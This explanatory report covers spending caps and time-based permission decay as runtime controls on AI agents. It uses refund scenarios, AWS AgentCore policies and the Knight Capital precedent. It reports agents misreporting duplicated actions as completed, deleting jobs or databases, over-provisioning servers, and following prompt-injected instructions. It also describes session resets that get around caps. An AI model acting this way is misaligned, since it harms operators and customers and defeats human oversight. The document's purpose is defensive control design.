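# Cumulative exposure caps and progressive trust decay as limits on runaway AI agents

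## What the two limits are and what they are meant to stop

A cumulative exposure cap and trust decay are two controls on AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by acting on other computer systems. The cap limits the total value of what an agent does in one run. Trust decay narrows what the agent may do the longer it works without a person checking in. Both are meant to stop an agent that goes wrong from doing a great deal of damage, before anybody notices, through small actions that are each permitted by the rules.

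### Agents, sessions and the enforcement point

An agent works towards its goal by calling tools, which are pieces of software that act on other systems, for example by searching a database, sending an email or issuing a refund. The model writes a request that names the tool and its inputs. Surrounding software, called the harness, passes the request on and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, call the whole sequence an execution path. The paths they have seen range from a handful of steps to thousands. The same agent can take different paths through the same task on different days, so nobody can review its behaviour in advance as they would review a fixed program.

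OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent might respond when a software subscription is about to lapse, which would hold up invoice processing. The employee recognises that renewal is a new commitment and asks someone whether to go ahead. The conventional software stops, because renewal falls outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewal helps with the task and pay for it, and the payment may go to an approved vendor for a permitted amount.

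A session is one continuous run of an agent under one grant of authority, including any further agents it starts. Designers choose where a session begins and ends. *The Agent Access Model*, a design by Silverlock published by the network company Cloudflare, treats each task as a separate run whose credentials expire with it, even if one long-lived service handles many tasks. If a customer-service agent opened a new session for each customer, a session total would reset each time and limit very little. The ceiling would then have to cover a time window, such as a day.

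An enforcement point outside the model applies these limits by allowing or refusing each action. In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, Errico's (2026) specification for such components, it intercepts every tool call before the call runs, because agents make hundreds of calls a minute, too many for a human to review. Written instructions to the model are a poor substitute. In the talk *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, Malhotra (2026), an engineer who works on Anthropic's code-testing systems, says one such instruction works about 80 percent of the time. An enforcement point that counts and compares numbers doesn't have to interpret the agent's reasons, so arguments can't change its decision.

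### How an agent runs away

A runaway agent keeps taking harmful or useless actions because nothing in its own operation stops it. It does not need a hostile aim, and the most common causes are ordinary.

When a payment service doesn't reply to an agent's request to charge a customer, the agent can't tell whether the charge failed, or whether it went through and only the reply was lost. If the charge went through, retrying bills the customer twice. Services can prevent this with an idempotency key, a label on the request that makes the service act on it only once, however many copies arrive.

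Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how agents cope with such faults, using six simulated services and a ledger of what actually happened. When the records could show whether an action had already happened, leading models instructed to act exactly once duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, and weaker models in 18%. When the first request was still in transit and not yet in the records, the leading models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. Li injected the faults on purpose, so these are not error rates for ordinary work. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so operators can't rely on the agent to alert them.

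Small changes in wording can affect whether an agent reuses a valid key. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key with another string beside it. Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the other string was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two sibling models reused the valid key every time. A single duplicate becomes a runaway only if the fault persists and the agent keeps trying. Such retry loops are the largest group in the catalogue of cost overruns in *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026).

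An agent can also misread its goal and act on the misreading quickly. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes an agent whose owner gave it full access to an account at AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and a deadline to scan DN42, a hobbyist network that runs mostly on small servers. The agent ordered five machines with 48 processors each, plus load balancers, then repeatedly reapplied the order, creating duplicates of everything. The owner found out a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30. By the hobbyists' estimates, a $5-a-month server would have been enough. Kelly, who writes for a vendor of agent controls, cautions that these facts come from a write-up by the network operator Lan Tian and from the agent's owner, and that outsiders can't check the underlying records.

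TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* describes a milder version, a simulation in which the testing firm Vals AI told six assistants to recover a fare after the claim deadline had passed. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 50 of them to one MP's office, while Opus 5.5 sent eight in twelve simulated weeks. The instructions encouraged excess ("I don't care what it takes"). Each model had only one run, so the gap between the two may be partly luck.

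An agent can also cause harm by following instructions that an outsider has hidden in the emails, web pages or support tickets it reads, an attack known as prompt injection. Kaptein and colleagues describe a scenario in which a customer-service agent opens a ticket with planted instructions and then discloses account data. Opening a ticket and answering a query are both permitted, so a check on either step alone finds nothing wrong.

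Finally, agents can hand work to sub-agents, which can multiply a mistake. If a lead agent passes its misreading of a returns policy to ten helpers, they may issue wrong refunds ten times as fast, and if each helper has its own limit, the total loss can be ten times as large. OpenAI lists "runaway or cascading execution" among the failures companies should test for, and recommends enforceable limits on both delegation and execution.

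### A documented case

Many stories of runaway agents come from companies that sell protection against them. For example, TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* reports a warning from the security firm Forcepoint that one simple request could trigger hundreds of operations and run up a large bill. The mechanism is plausible, but the article doesn't name a customer this has happened to.

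Malhotra, an engineer, gives a firmer example from near his own work. A cleanup agent had listed computing jobs that looked unused and was about to delete them. One step of its selection procedure returned nothing, which removed the filter, so the selection matched every job instead of a few. The agent deleted about 200 jobs in 90 seconds, affecting the work of roughly 20 engineers. Some were long training runs that may not have saved their progress, so nobody knows how much work was permanently lost.

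The agent was using its operator's credentials, and the operator was allowed to delete jobs. No single deletion broke a rule, and the harm came from the number of deletions. A cap on the total would have taken effect within seconds, but a schedule that narrows permissions over hours would not have helped, because the episode lasted only a minute and a half.

The best-known deletion story, however, involves a single command. In The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, says a coding agent used that command to erase the company's production database and backups in nine seconds. A running total does little to stop a single catastrophic action unless the system assigns that action enough exposure to refuse it outright.

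### The refund example

Suppose a retailer's customer-service agent may refund up to $200 at a time. The $200 is a per-action limit, which means the enforcement point checks each refund against it without counting earlier ones. Some agents don't have even a per-action limit. Auth0, which sells access-control software, describes a support agent whose billing permission has no setting for amount, so a request for a $10,000 refund goes through.

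At 6 p.m. on a Friday, the supervisor reviews the agent's work and goes home. A badly edited returns page goes live as she leaves, and the agent starts to treat every late parcel as grounds for a full refund. It issues 20 wrong refunds an hour, worth $150 each, until she returns at 9 a.m. on Monday. Those 63 hours are the detection delay, the time between the first harmful action and someone stopping the agent. All 1,260 refunds pass the $200 check, and together they cost the retailer $189,000.

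A cumulative exposure cap limits the total value of all the agent's actions in a session or time window. With a cap of $5,000 on the weekend's session, the enforcement point would block the thirty-fourth refund, at about 7:40 on Friday evening. The agent could keep answering customers, but it could pay out at most the remaining $50 until a person renewed its allowance.

Trust decay reduces the agent's permissions as time passes since the last human check-in, which is any action by a person that the system accepts as renewing the agent's authority. If the last check-in was at 6 p.m. on Friday, and the schedule cut the refund limit to $50 after four hours and to zero after eight, the agent would keep issuing wrong refunds at its full rate until 10 p.m. It could then issue only refunds of up to $50 until 2 a.m. on Saturday, and none after that.

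Neither control depends on detecting that the refunds are wrong. This is their main attraction, since nobody has noticed the problem on Friday evening. The drawback is that an agent doing its job perfectly would reach the same limits at the same points.

### Action value and compute budgets

The cap applies to action value, which is the money or other priced harm at stake in the agent's actions. Many products advertised as limiting an agent's spending instead limit what the agent costs to run. This kind of limit is a compute budget, and it may cover the model's tokens (the fragments of text for which providers charge), tool calls, or elapsed time. AWS recommends using several at once, with limits for each cycle of the agent's reasoning, each task and each day, and a separate ceiling on tool calls per session.

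Suppose each refund in the example costs five cents in computing. Processing the weekend's 1,260 wrong refunds would then cost $63, so a compute budget of $100 would never interrupt them, even as the company paid out $189,000. An agent stuck rereading the same document spends heavily on tokens but harms no customer, so a cap on action value would not stop it.

The DN42 bill counts as action value rather than compute because the agent ordered the servers with its tools. A limit on the agent's own tokens would not have covered them. The cap also has to count the value of each action when the agent takes it. AWS's billing data can lag by up to 24 hours, as InfoQ explains, so an alert based on the bill can arrive after the money is spent.

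### Three meanings of "trust decay"

When paired with the cap, trust decay means narrowing what an agent may do the longer it runs unattended. People who build agents also use this phrase, or similar ones, for two other arrangements, and evidence for any one of the three is not evidence for the others.

The Delegation Risk Framework's *Temporal Patterns*, a collection of design patterns, describes "Trust Decay" as a reputation score that falls while an agent is idle. At the standard rate of 1% a day, the score halves after about 69 days without activity, and the agent's permissions shrink with it. Each successful task restarts the idle period. The scheme is nearly useless in the Friday evening case because the agent is busy all weekend, and if the system counts each completed refund as a success, the score holds steady or rises while the losses grow.

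The same collection describes a closer match, called the "Dead Man's Switch". It measures the time since the last human check-in, regardless of what the agent has been doing. For an autonomous agent, the suggested interval is one hour, with a warning at 15 minutes, after which the system suspends operations. Trust decay, as used in the refund example, is a graduated form of this switch that removes permissions in steps instead of all at once. The framework offers its intervals as guidelines and reports no trials of them.

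Trust can also narrow after a risky event, as in Silverlock's Trust Ratchet. When an agent reads protected data, for example, the system removes its routes for sending data outside for the rest of the task. The ratchet doesn't depend on elapsed time, so an agent that never touched protected data could issue refunds until Monday with its permissions intact. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes permissions based on the agent's record, which widen with sustained reliability and shrink when performance degrades. Such a system would act on the wrong refunds only after something had marked them as wrong.

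## The case for capping the total value of a session's actions

The argument for a cumulative cap is that checks on single actions don't limit their total. In the refund example, every wrong refund passed its check while the total climbed to $189,000. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, which announced session-based rules for agents in August 2026, describes an agent that places a series of orders, each below the amount that needs approval, while nothing adds them up against the budget. A lower per-action limit doesn't solve this, because an agent can place a thousand small orders almost as easily as ten large ones.

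### Why the rule needs a history

Kaptein and colleagues formalise the argument by treating a policy as a function with four inputs: the agent's identity, the steps it has completed, the action it proposes next, and a record shared by all of the organisation's agents. The function returns the probability that the proposed action breaks the policy. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. It returns 0 if that type is on the agent's list of permitted actions, and 1 if it isn't. A per-action limit also uses the amount of the proposed action, but it still ignores the completed steps.

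A function that ignores completed steps can't enforce a total. Suppose two sessions each have a ceiling of $5,000, and the agent has paid out nothing so far in the first and $4,900 in the second. If both agents now propose a $200 refund, the enforcement point must allow it in the first session and refuse it in the second. But the function receives identical inputs in both sessions, so it must return the same answer, which is wrong for one of them.

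The enforcement point doesn't have to reread the whole history at every step. Kaptein and colleagues note that most policies need only a few numbers, which a system can update after each action with a small, constant amount of computation. A cap needs little more than a running total. The function is also deterministic, so an auditor who has the total and the proposed action can reproduce any decision.

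The closest of the paper's example policies to a money cap is a limit on the number of steps, with a score that rises steadily to 1 at a set maximum. The paper reports no experiments, and two of its three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, the company whose policy engine serves as its example. Its logical point about which rules a given kind of check can express doesn't depend on data, but the paper offers no evidence on how much money a cap saves in practice.

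### The cap rule and its bound

Let B be the cap, S the value the session has already spent, R the value reserved for actions still under way, and v the value of the proposed action. The enforcement point allows the action only if

S + R + v ≤ B.

When the enforcement point allows an action, it adds v to R before the action runs. If the action succeeds, the enforcement point adds the actual cost to S and removes the reservation from R. If the action definitely failed, the enforcement point only removes the reservation. If the result is unknown, as when a payment service doesn't reply, it keeps the reservation until someone finds out what happened.

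Under this rule the spent value, S, can't exceed B. Both S and R start at zero. Their sum rises only when the enforcement point allows a new action, which it does only if the new sum is no greater than B. Recording a success can't raise the sum, provided the action cost no more than the amount reserved for it, and recording a failure lowers it. So S + R never exceeds B, and neither does S, which is part of that sum. The proof holds whether the agent's actions result from a retry loop, a misread goal or an instruction planted by an attacker.

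The reserved amount matters because agents often start several actions at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives the example of three $2,000 transfers that arrive before any of them has finished. A $5,000 cap that counts only completed transfers allows all three, because the total is still zero when each one is checked, while a cap that counts requested transfers blocks the third.

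The proof bounds only the loss that the system counts. For the bound to cover actual losses, every action has to pass through the enforcement point, and the value reserved for each action has to be at least as large as the loss it could cause. If a company assigns a value of $0 to deleting a database, the agent can delete it under any cap. When an agent rents servers, as in the DN42 case, the system has to reserve enough to cover the longest time they might run.

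### What the cap takes out of the calculation

Without a cap, the loss from a runaway agent is roughly the value of each action times the number of actions per hour times the detection delay in hours. A company can limit the value and rate of actions in advance, but the delay is much harder to control because it depends on when somebody happens to notice. With a cap that doesn't reset, the loss is that product or the cap, whichever is smaller.

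Suppose the retailer's agent develops a faster fault than the one in the earlier example. A loop makes it issue the maximum $200 refund every two seconds, from 6 p.m. on Friday until a supervisor stops it at 6 a.m. on Monday. In those 60 hours it issues 108,000 refunds, worth $21.6 million. Halving the per-action limit to $100 would still allow a loss of $10.8 million.

A $5,000 session cap allows 25 refunds and blocks the 26th, less than a minute after the fault began. If Monday is a holiday and nobody checks until Tuesday morning, the uncapped loss grows by $8.64 million, while the capped loss stays at $5,000.

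### Windows and resets

That result assumes that the running total never resets automatically. Many caps do reset, because an agent that works for months would otherwise use up any fixed allowance on legitimate refunds. How the cap resets considerably changes the loss from the same weekend fault.

| How the $5,000 allowance renews | When the faulty agent can pay out | Loss by 6 a.m. Monday |
|---|---|---|
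| Only when a person renews it (lifetime) | Friday at 6 p.m. | $5,000 |
| As each refund becomes 24 hours old (rolling) | 6 p.m. on Friday, Saturday and Sunday | $15,000 |
| Every midnight (fixed) | Friday at 6 p.m., then just after midnight on Saturday, Sunday and Monday | $20,000 |
| No cap | All weekend | $21.6 million |

A fixed window is the simplest to build because it needs only one counter and a clock, but it is weak at the boundary between windows. Under a daily cap of $5,000 that resets at midnight, an agent can spend $5,000 just before midnight and another $5,000 just after, for a total of $10,000 within two minutes.

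A rolling window avoids this by adding up the refunds from the 24 hours before each new action, so no 24-hour period can contain more than $5,000 of refunds. But the system has to store the time and amount of each recent action.

A lifetime cap covers the agent's entire grant of authority. For a session that runs all weekend, a session cap with no reset is a lifetime cap. A lifetime cap gives the tightest bound, but someone has to renew it, possibly every day for a busy agent.

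If a cap resets automatically, the possible loss again depends on how long a fault goes undetected, because it grows by one allowance for every window that passes unnoticed. Short windows are the worst in this respect. A rolling cap of $5,000 an hour would let through $300,000 over the 60 hours. Such a cap slows the loss but doesn't stop it. Companies can combine types of cap, such as an hourly one to slow the loss and a lifetime one to stop it, and require each action to fit under both.

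### Sizing the cap

The natural starting point for setting B is a record of the total value of each legitimate session. The spread of these totals is more useful than the average, because the cap will interrupt the unusually large sessions. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes a feature that helps with this in AgentCore, its platform for running agents: a log-only mode that records what a rule would have decided without enforcing the decision. Kaptein and colleagues also recommend a trial period without enforcement, because a rule that looks reasonable can still block a lot of useful work.

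Say the retailer logs 1,000 legitimate sessions in this way. Ten total between $5,000 and $6,000, two total between $6,000 and $7,000, and none goes higher. The retailer estimates that each wrongful stop costs $150 in staff time and lost goodwill. It also expects one runaway in every 1,000 sessions and assumes the runaway will spend the full amount the cap allows. Raising the cap from $5,000 to $6,000 would save $1,500 by avoiding ten wrongful stops and add $1,000 to the expected loss from the runaway, for a net gain of $500. Raising it again to $7,000 would save only $300 by avoiding two more stops and add another $1,000 to the expected loss.

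The rate of runaways is the least certain number here, because few companies will have seen enough of them to estimate it. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the second increase would also be worthwhile. The log may also be a poor basis for the cap. If a slow fault went unnoticed during the trial, its totals will be counted as legitimate and push the cap up, and a cap based on November's refunds may be far too low for the returns that follow Christmas.

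A company can also base the cap on how much it could bear to lose in a session that nobody was watching. If legitimate sessions need more than that, the company has to split the work into shorter sessions or have a person renew the allowance partway through.

A cap set too low causes problems beyond the stopped sessions. Customers wait for money they are owed, and a half-finished task may be harder to repair than one the agent never started. A supervisor who gets a renewal request every afternoon and never finds anything wrong is also likely to start approving them unread, and each approval adds another B to the possible loss. Kaptein and colleagues give the extreme case of an overly strict limit, a policy engine that has no violations because it blocks every task.

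A softer option is to slow the agent down as it approaches its limit. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends this for compute budgets, so that ordinary heavy use doesn't end in a sudden stop. A retailer could do the same with refunds by adding a delay once the total passes, say, 80% of the cap. This gives staff more time to look before the agent halts, though the maximum payout stays the same.

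### Rare and very large losses

Past sessions are a reasonable guide to how much legitimate work costs, but not to runaway losses, because the largest losses are rare and the next one may exceed everything on record. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, work out what a cap does under these conditions. They study the running time of security testing tools, so their cap is a compute budget, but the mathematics applies to any quantity with the same pattern.

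They model the running time X of an uncapped tool with a Pareto distribution. The probability that X exceeds x is (m/x)^α, where m is the shortest possible time and α measures how quickly long runs become rare. When α is 1 or less, the expected running time is infinite. However many runs one averages, a longer one will eventually outweigh the rest. A cap makes the expectation finite because no run can count for more than the cap.

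Suppose that every runaway session would lose at least $200 if nothing stopped it, and that α is 1. Half of these sessions would lose more than $400, and one in a hundred would lose more than $20,000. The expected loss without a cap is infinite. With a $5,000 cap it is 200 × (1 + ln 25), or about $844, and doubling the cap to $10,000 raises it only to about $982.

A retailer can't lose an infinite amount, but the average of its past losses is a poor predictor of the next one, so a company that sets money aside based on that average may have far too little. With a cap, the company can use a limit it chose instead of an unreliable estimate.

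Noumi and colleagues also derive the best cap for a single run, which is αv/c minutes if a completed run is worth v and each minute costs c. With v at $60, c at $1 and α at 0.5, the cap is 30 minutes. In their model, setting the cap too low costs much more than setting it too high, so they advise choosing a higher cap when α is uncertain. Their curves are model predictions, and they don't report measured running times.

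This advice applies only partly to caps on action value. In the model, many runs will finish if given a little longer, and a finished run is worth something. But an unnoticed refund loop doesn't finish and spends the whole cap, so each extra dollar of allowance is another dollar lost. A generous cap is therefore justified only by the legitimate sessions that a tight one would interrupt.

Noumi and colleagues also recommend reserving 5 to 10% of the session budget for reporting, so that an agent that has spent the rest can still list what it left undone. A refund agent could do the same if it could still read records and write messages after its money ran out.

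### Session caps in AWS's AgentCore

AgentCore sends an agent's tool calls through a gateway that enforces policies. AWS calls the session-based rules it added in August temporal policies. Customers write them in Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar, AWS's earlier policy language. Unlike Cedar rules, which apply to one request at a time, Dogwood rules can also use the record of what the agent has already done in the session.

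AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a private bank whose agent trades on behalf of clients. The bank wants to limit each session to $60,000 in total trades. Trades of $15,000 and $22,000 go through, bringing the total to $37,000. A third trade of $30,000 would bring it to $67,000, so the gateway refuses it, although a trade of less than $23,000 would still be allowed.

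The sample code for this example doesn't match the text. It adds up requests for market prices instead of trades, so a bank that copied it would have a $60,000 cap that ignored every trade.

AWS's product documentation, *Authoring temporal policies*, correctly adds up the transfers themselves. Its example policy refuses a transfer that would bring the session's total transfers over the last five minutes to $3,000 or more. If an agent attempts three $1,000 transfers within five minutes, the gateway allows the first two and refuses the third.

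The five-minute window makes this rule much weaker than its threshold suggests. The faulty refund agent could issue 14 refunds worth $2,800 in total every five minutes, or about $2 million over the 60 hours. The same page has a version with a 24-hour window and a $60,000 ceiling. Its threshold is 20 times higher, yet it would limit the weekend's loss to just under $180,000.

Twenty-four hours is also the longest window AWS allows. In a session that lasts longer than a day, the earliest trades drop out of the total, so a customer can't set a lifetime cap with these rules alone. Customers also can't yet make the total reset at midnight, but InfoQ lists windows based on clock time among the features AWS plans to add.

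The rule adds up the amounts the agent requests, and a request stays in the total even if the transfer fails, so the rule tends to err by refusing too much. It can't count an action whose request doesn't include a price. For instance, an order for five servers may name the type of machine but not the cost, which appears only on the bill.

The bound also depends on who decides when a session starts. The software that calls the gateway supplies the session's identifier, and each new identifier starts a new total at zero. AWS warns customers that a session limit does not protect against a caller who can open another session.

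A less obvious reset happens when an administrator adds or updates a temporal policy. This closes the open sessions, and the agent's next session starts with an empty history. An administrator who notices something odd and tightens the cap therefore also gives the agent a fresh allowance. Suspending the agent first would be safer.

Using the session's history has drawbacks. AWS has tools that can analyse a set of Cedar rules mathematically, for example to prove that no request can get around a prohibition, but they don't work on temporal conditions. Each decision can also take longer as the log grows.

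### Limits on agents' wallets

Payment companies have reached similar designs by limiting the account that the money leaves. A cap on total spending is most clearly needed for very small payments, where a per-action limit is almost useless because no single payment is large enough to matter. Verdict's *AWS taps Coinbase and Stripe to enable USDC micropayments for AI agents* describes a service through which agents pay for web pages, data and other agents' work, usually less than a dollar at a time and sometimes a fraction of a cent. The service limits what the agent may spend in each session, and the user must authorise the agent before it can use the wallet.

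Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, and Fireblocks, which provides systems for companies that hold digital assets, both limit the size of each transaction and the total over a period. In Fireblocks' policy rules, an amount can apply to one transfer or to the sum of transfers over a set time. A rule can block a transfer that exceeds the amount or require named people to approve it. Requiring approval suits a company whose legitimate totals vary a lot, because an unusually busy day then takes a few minutes of somebody's attention instead of halting the agent.

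Unlike a limit attached to a session, a limit attached to a wallet doesn't reset when the agent opens a new session, because the money still leaves from the same place. But it covers only what the agent pays for from that wallet, so an agent that also deletes files or changes prices needs another limit for those actions.

These product pages describe what a customer can configure, but none reports how often the limits stopped a faulty agent, how much money they saved, or how often they interrupted legitimate work.

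### The precedent from stock trading

Fast, individually acceptable actions were a problem in stock trading long before AI agents. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, for brokers whose systems send orders to exchanges. It requires automatic controls that reject any order that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital threshold. These thresholds apply to the aggregate, so they work as cumulative caps. The rule separately requires brokers to reject orders that have an unreasonable price or size or look like duplicates.

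The SEC lets each broker set the size of the thresholds. The broker must keep the controls under its direct and exclusive control and review at least once a year whether they work.

The best-known failure under this rule happened at Knight Capital, then one of the largest US stock-trading firms, on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had installed new software on the system that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. The missed server still held an old function that split a customer's order into smaller ones. That function was supposed to stop once the small orders added up to the full amount. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that kept this count to another part of the system and never retested the old function. The server therefore kept sending small orders after the customers' orders had been filled.

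Over about 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, the system made more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

Human attention didn't help much. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff didn't usually read them. After trading started, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which caused those servers to run the old function too.

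Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted positions, but hadn't connected the limit to the system that sent the orders, so the orders continued after the account exceeded it. The unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion, an average of almost $2.5 million a second. At that pace, the faulty server would have reached a working $2 million limit in about one second.

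The loss was about 7% of the positions, which shows how an exposure cap differs from a loss limit. The cap counts everything at stake, even though most of that value may be recoverable. This makes the cap cautious for shares, because a firm can usually sell what it bought by mistake. But a retailer may recover very little of a wrongful refund.

The SEC found that Knight Capital violated Rule 15c3-5 by failing to link an account to automatic, firm-wide limits, and the firm paid $12 million to settle the case. The case is evidence of what can happen without a working aggregate limit, but it doesn't show how much such limits save the brokers that have them. Trading also differs from an agent's work in that every trade has a market price, which many of an agent's actions lack.

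## The case for shrinking permissions while no human is present

A cumulative cap stays the same however long the agent runs unsupervised. If the refund agent has $3,000 of its allowance left when the supervisor leaves on Friday evening, it may spend it a minute later or fifty hours later, on Sunday night. People who favour trust decay think the agent should have less freedom by Sunday. They argue that its instructions may no longer fit the circumstances, that its mistakes may have piled up, and that nobody has been there to notice. These arguments come from different people, and they don't all support timing the decay in the same way.

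### The instruction goes stale

A person authorises an agent based on facts that can change while the agent is working. This problem is the main subject of *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, an editor's draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, a digital identity standards group. The draft compares it to a software flaw called time-of-check to time-of-use, in which a program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts on the old result. If an agent's credentials renew automatically at 3 a.m., that doesn't show that anyone still wants the task they approved the morning before.

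*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 real cases of failure between people and agents. In 44 of them (about 6%), a grant of access or authority outlasted its original conditions, and in 28 of those, agents carried old permissions into new activities. Some products make this easier by storing approvals so that users don't have to answer the same question twice. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026), which examines how eight production coding agents store approvals, calls the permission that survives "residual authority".

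A time limit is less clearly the right remedy. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories for three agent products. In five, an approval remained in force after the facts it depended on had changed. In the other 12, the approval had never covered what the agent did, and no time limit would have fixed that. He proposes checking, when an action takes effect, that a current approval covers exactly that action. If a system can do this, checking the approval's age as well adds little.

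Practitioners who worry about stale permissions often reject time limits too. In *AI Security*, Kolhe (2026), who works on agent products at the identity company Okta, cites an estimate that credentials stay active for an average of 47 days after anyone needs them. He wants companies to revoke access when the task ends rather than after an arbitrary period. The blog post *Consent Decay in Agentic Systems* also recommends that permissions expire when the task is complete, regardless of the date.

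Bucci and colleagues take a middle position. They argue that authority should in principle end when its justification ends, and that a time limit is a practical way to shorten the period in which an agent can use a stale grant. On this view, the time limit is a fallback for changes the system can't detect. The bad edit to the returns page was such a change, because nothing connected the website's text to the agent's permission to pay refunds.

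### Errors build on one another

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal et al., OpenAI, December 2023) points out that an agent often has to get a long sequence of actions right. Even if each action rarely fails, a failure somewhere in the sequence can be likely. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, an agent completes ten steps without error about 90% of the time, but a hundred steps only about 37% of the time.

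*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of 10,664 recorded runs, reports that success rates fall geometrically as tasks get longer. The fall was steepest in its cipher tasks, where one early wrong edit spoils every later step.

The formula counts steps rather than hours, so by its logic an agent that takes 2,000 steps in ten minutes needs checking more urgently than one that takes 20 steps over a weekend. It also assumes that every step is equally risky. The chance that the work contains an uncorrected mistake grows with each step, but experiments would have to show whether the risk of each new step also rises. The argument therefore supports limiting the number of steps between reviews. Elapsed time is a reasonable substitute only if the agent works at a steady pace. The practitioner guide *Governance Best Practices* recommends that a long-running agent pause every N actions or every T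 minutes, summarise its progress and ask for approval to continue.

### Nobody is there to notice

Shavit and colleagues also make the most direct proposal for a time limit based on human absence. They suggest that companies make agents periodically "time out" until a person reviews and reauthorises them, to reduce accidents from agents that run unsupervised for longer than anyone intended. They don't suggest an interval, and they warn that companies have to weigh the safety gained against the usefulness lost.

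Bucci and colleagues note that many systems check a person's authority only when a session begins. That was enough for older software because a person was present throughout the work, and an employee who loses authority halfway through a job stops. An agent continues until something stops it, so the draft asks standards bodies to define a signal for whether the person behind an agent can still direct or stop it. The signal has five values: normal, temporarily unavailable, impaired, unresponsive and permanently incapacitated.

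In that scheme, the effect of silence on the agent's authority depends on the reason for it. During an expected absence, the person's earlier instructions stay in force. If the person becomes unresponsive, control passes to somebody they named in advance. A supervisor who is asleep and one who has had a stroke may both leave a message unanswered for eight hours, but they call for different responses.

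The argument from absence doesn't require agents to become more dangerous over time. Suppose the refund agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of developing a fault in any hour, however long it has been running, and that the fault then costs $3,000 an hour until somebody looks. Over an unattended period of T hours, the expected loss is roughly

0.001 × $3,000 × T²/2.

The time is squared because a longer absence gives a fault more chances to begin and more time to run. The expected loss is $96 for an eight-hour night. A 63-hour weekend is about eight times as long, but its expected loss is roughly $6,000, about 62 times as much.

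This is the best argument for a clock that restarts at each human check-in, because the loss depends on the time between check-ins. A cumulative cap would also limit this loss. Trust decay adds more where the harm has no obvious price, such as the disclosure of a customer's records, because a company can withdraw permission to send records without deciding what each one is worth.

### Existing proposals and products

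OpenAI uses a severe form of this idea in a product. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent enters "Watch Mode" when it uses its visual browser in a sensitive setting, such as a logged-in bank or email account. If the user then becomes inactive or leaves the conversation, the agent pauses. It loses all its authority at once, but only where a mistake would be serious, so the user can still walk away while it does ordinary browsing. An OpenAI help page still lists Watch Mode among the agent's safeguards on certain sites.

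The course slides for UT Austin's *Authorization you build* give a similar rule for software that runs unattended. Each approval covers one exact action and expires after 15 minutes. If the operator is unavailable, the program must stop and never treat the silence as permission.

Other designs have a clock that restarts for reasons other than human presence. In *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026), an agent's robustness score falls exponentially from the date of its last certification, so a certified agent could work unattended all weekend and barely lose any standing. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) applies the phrase "trust decay" to add-on software that nobody has updated. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes credentials that lapse unless the agent's parent keeps sending proof that it is running, but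 the parent is also an agent and may be just as unsupervised.

The *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) describes a speculative design in which an owner's silence can activate an agent instead of restricting it. The agent carries out the owner's wishes after death. The design treats longer silence as stronger evidence of death and activates the agent once there is enough evidence. Any authenticated message from the owner cancels the process.

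All of these are design arguments or product choices. No controlled trial seems to have compared AI agents whose permissions shrink while no human is present with agents whose permissions stay fixed.

### The parts of a decay schedule

A working version needs a clock, a schedule, a floor and a renewal rule. The enforcement point should keep the clock where the agent can't change it. It should read the clock when an action runs, because otherwise an agent could queue a refund while it had full authority and pay it hours later. Sub-agents should inherit the clock of the agent that started them, or an agent could regain its full permissions by starting a sub-agent.

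The schedule sets which permissions remain as time passes. It can remove them in steps, lower a numeric limit in a straight line, or lower it exponentially, by the same proportion in every equal period. Exponential decay is fastest at the start, although *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* describes it as slow at first and faster later. An allowance of $1,000 an hour with a two-hour half-life falls by $500 in the first two hours and by $250 in the next two. A company that wants a gentle start has to add a grace period or choose another curve.

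The floor is the level at which permissions stop shrinking. It may be zero, but stopping the agent suddenly can leave a job half done, such as an order cancelled at the warehouse but not in the accounts. One solution is a floor that lets the agent finish or reverse what it has started. A floor that allows continued spending is riskier, because even $20 an hour adds up to $1,260 over the weekend.

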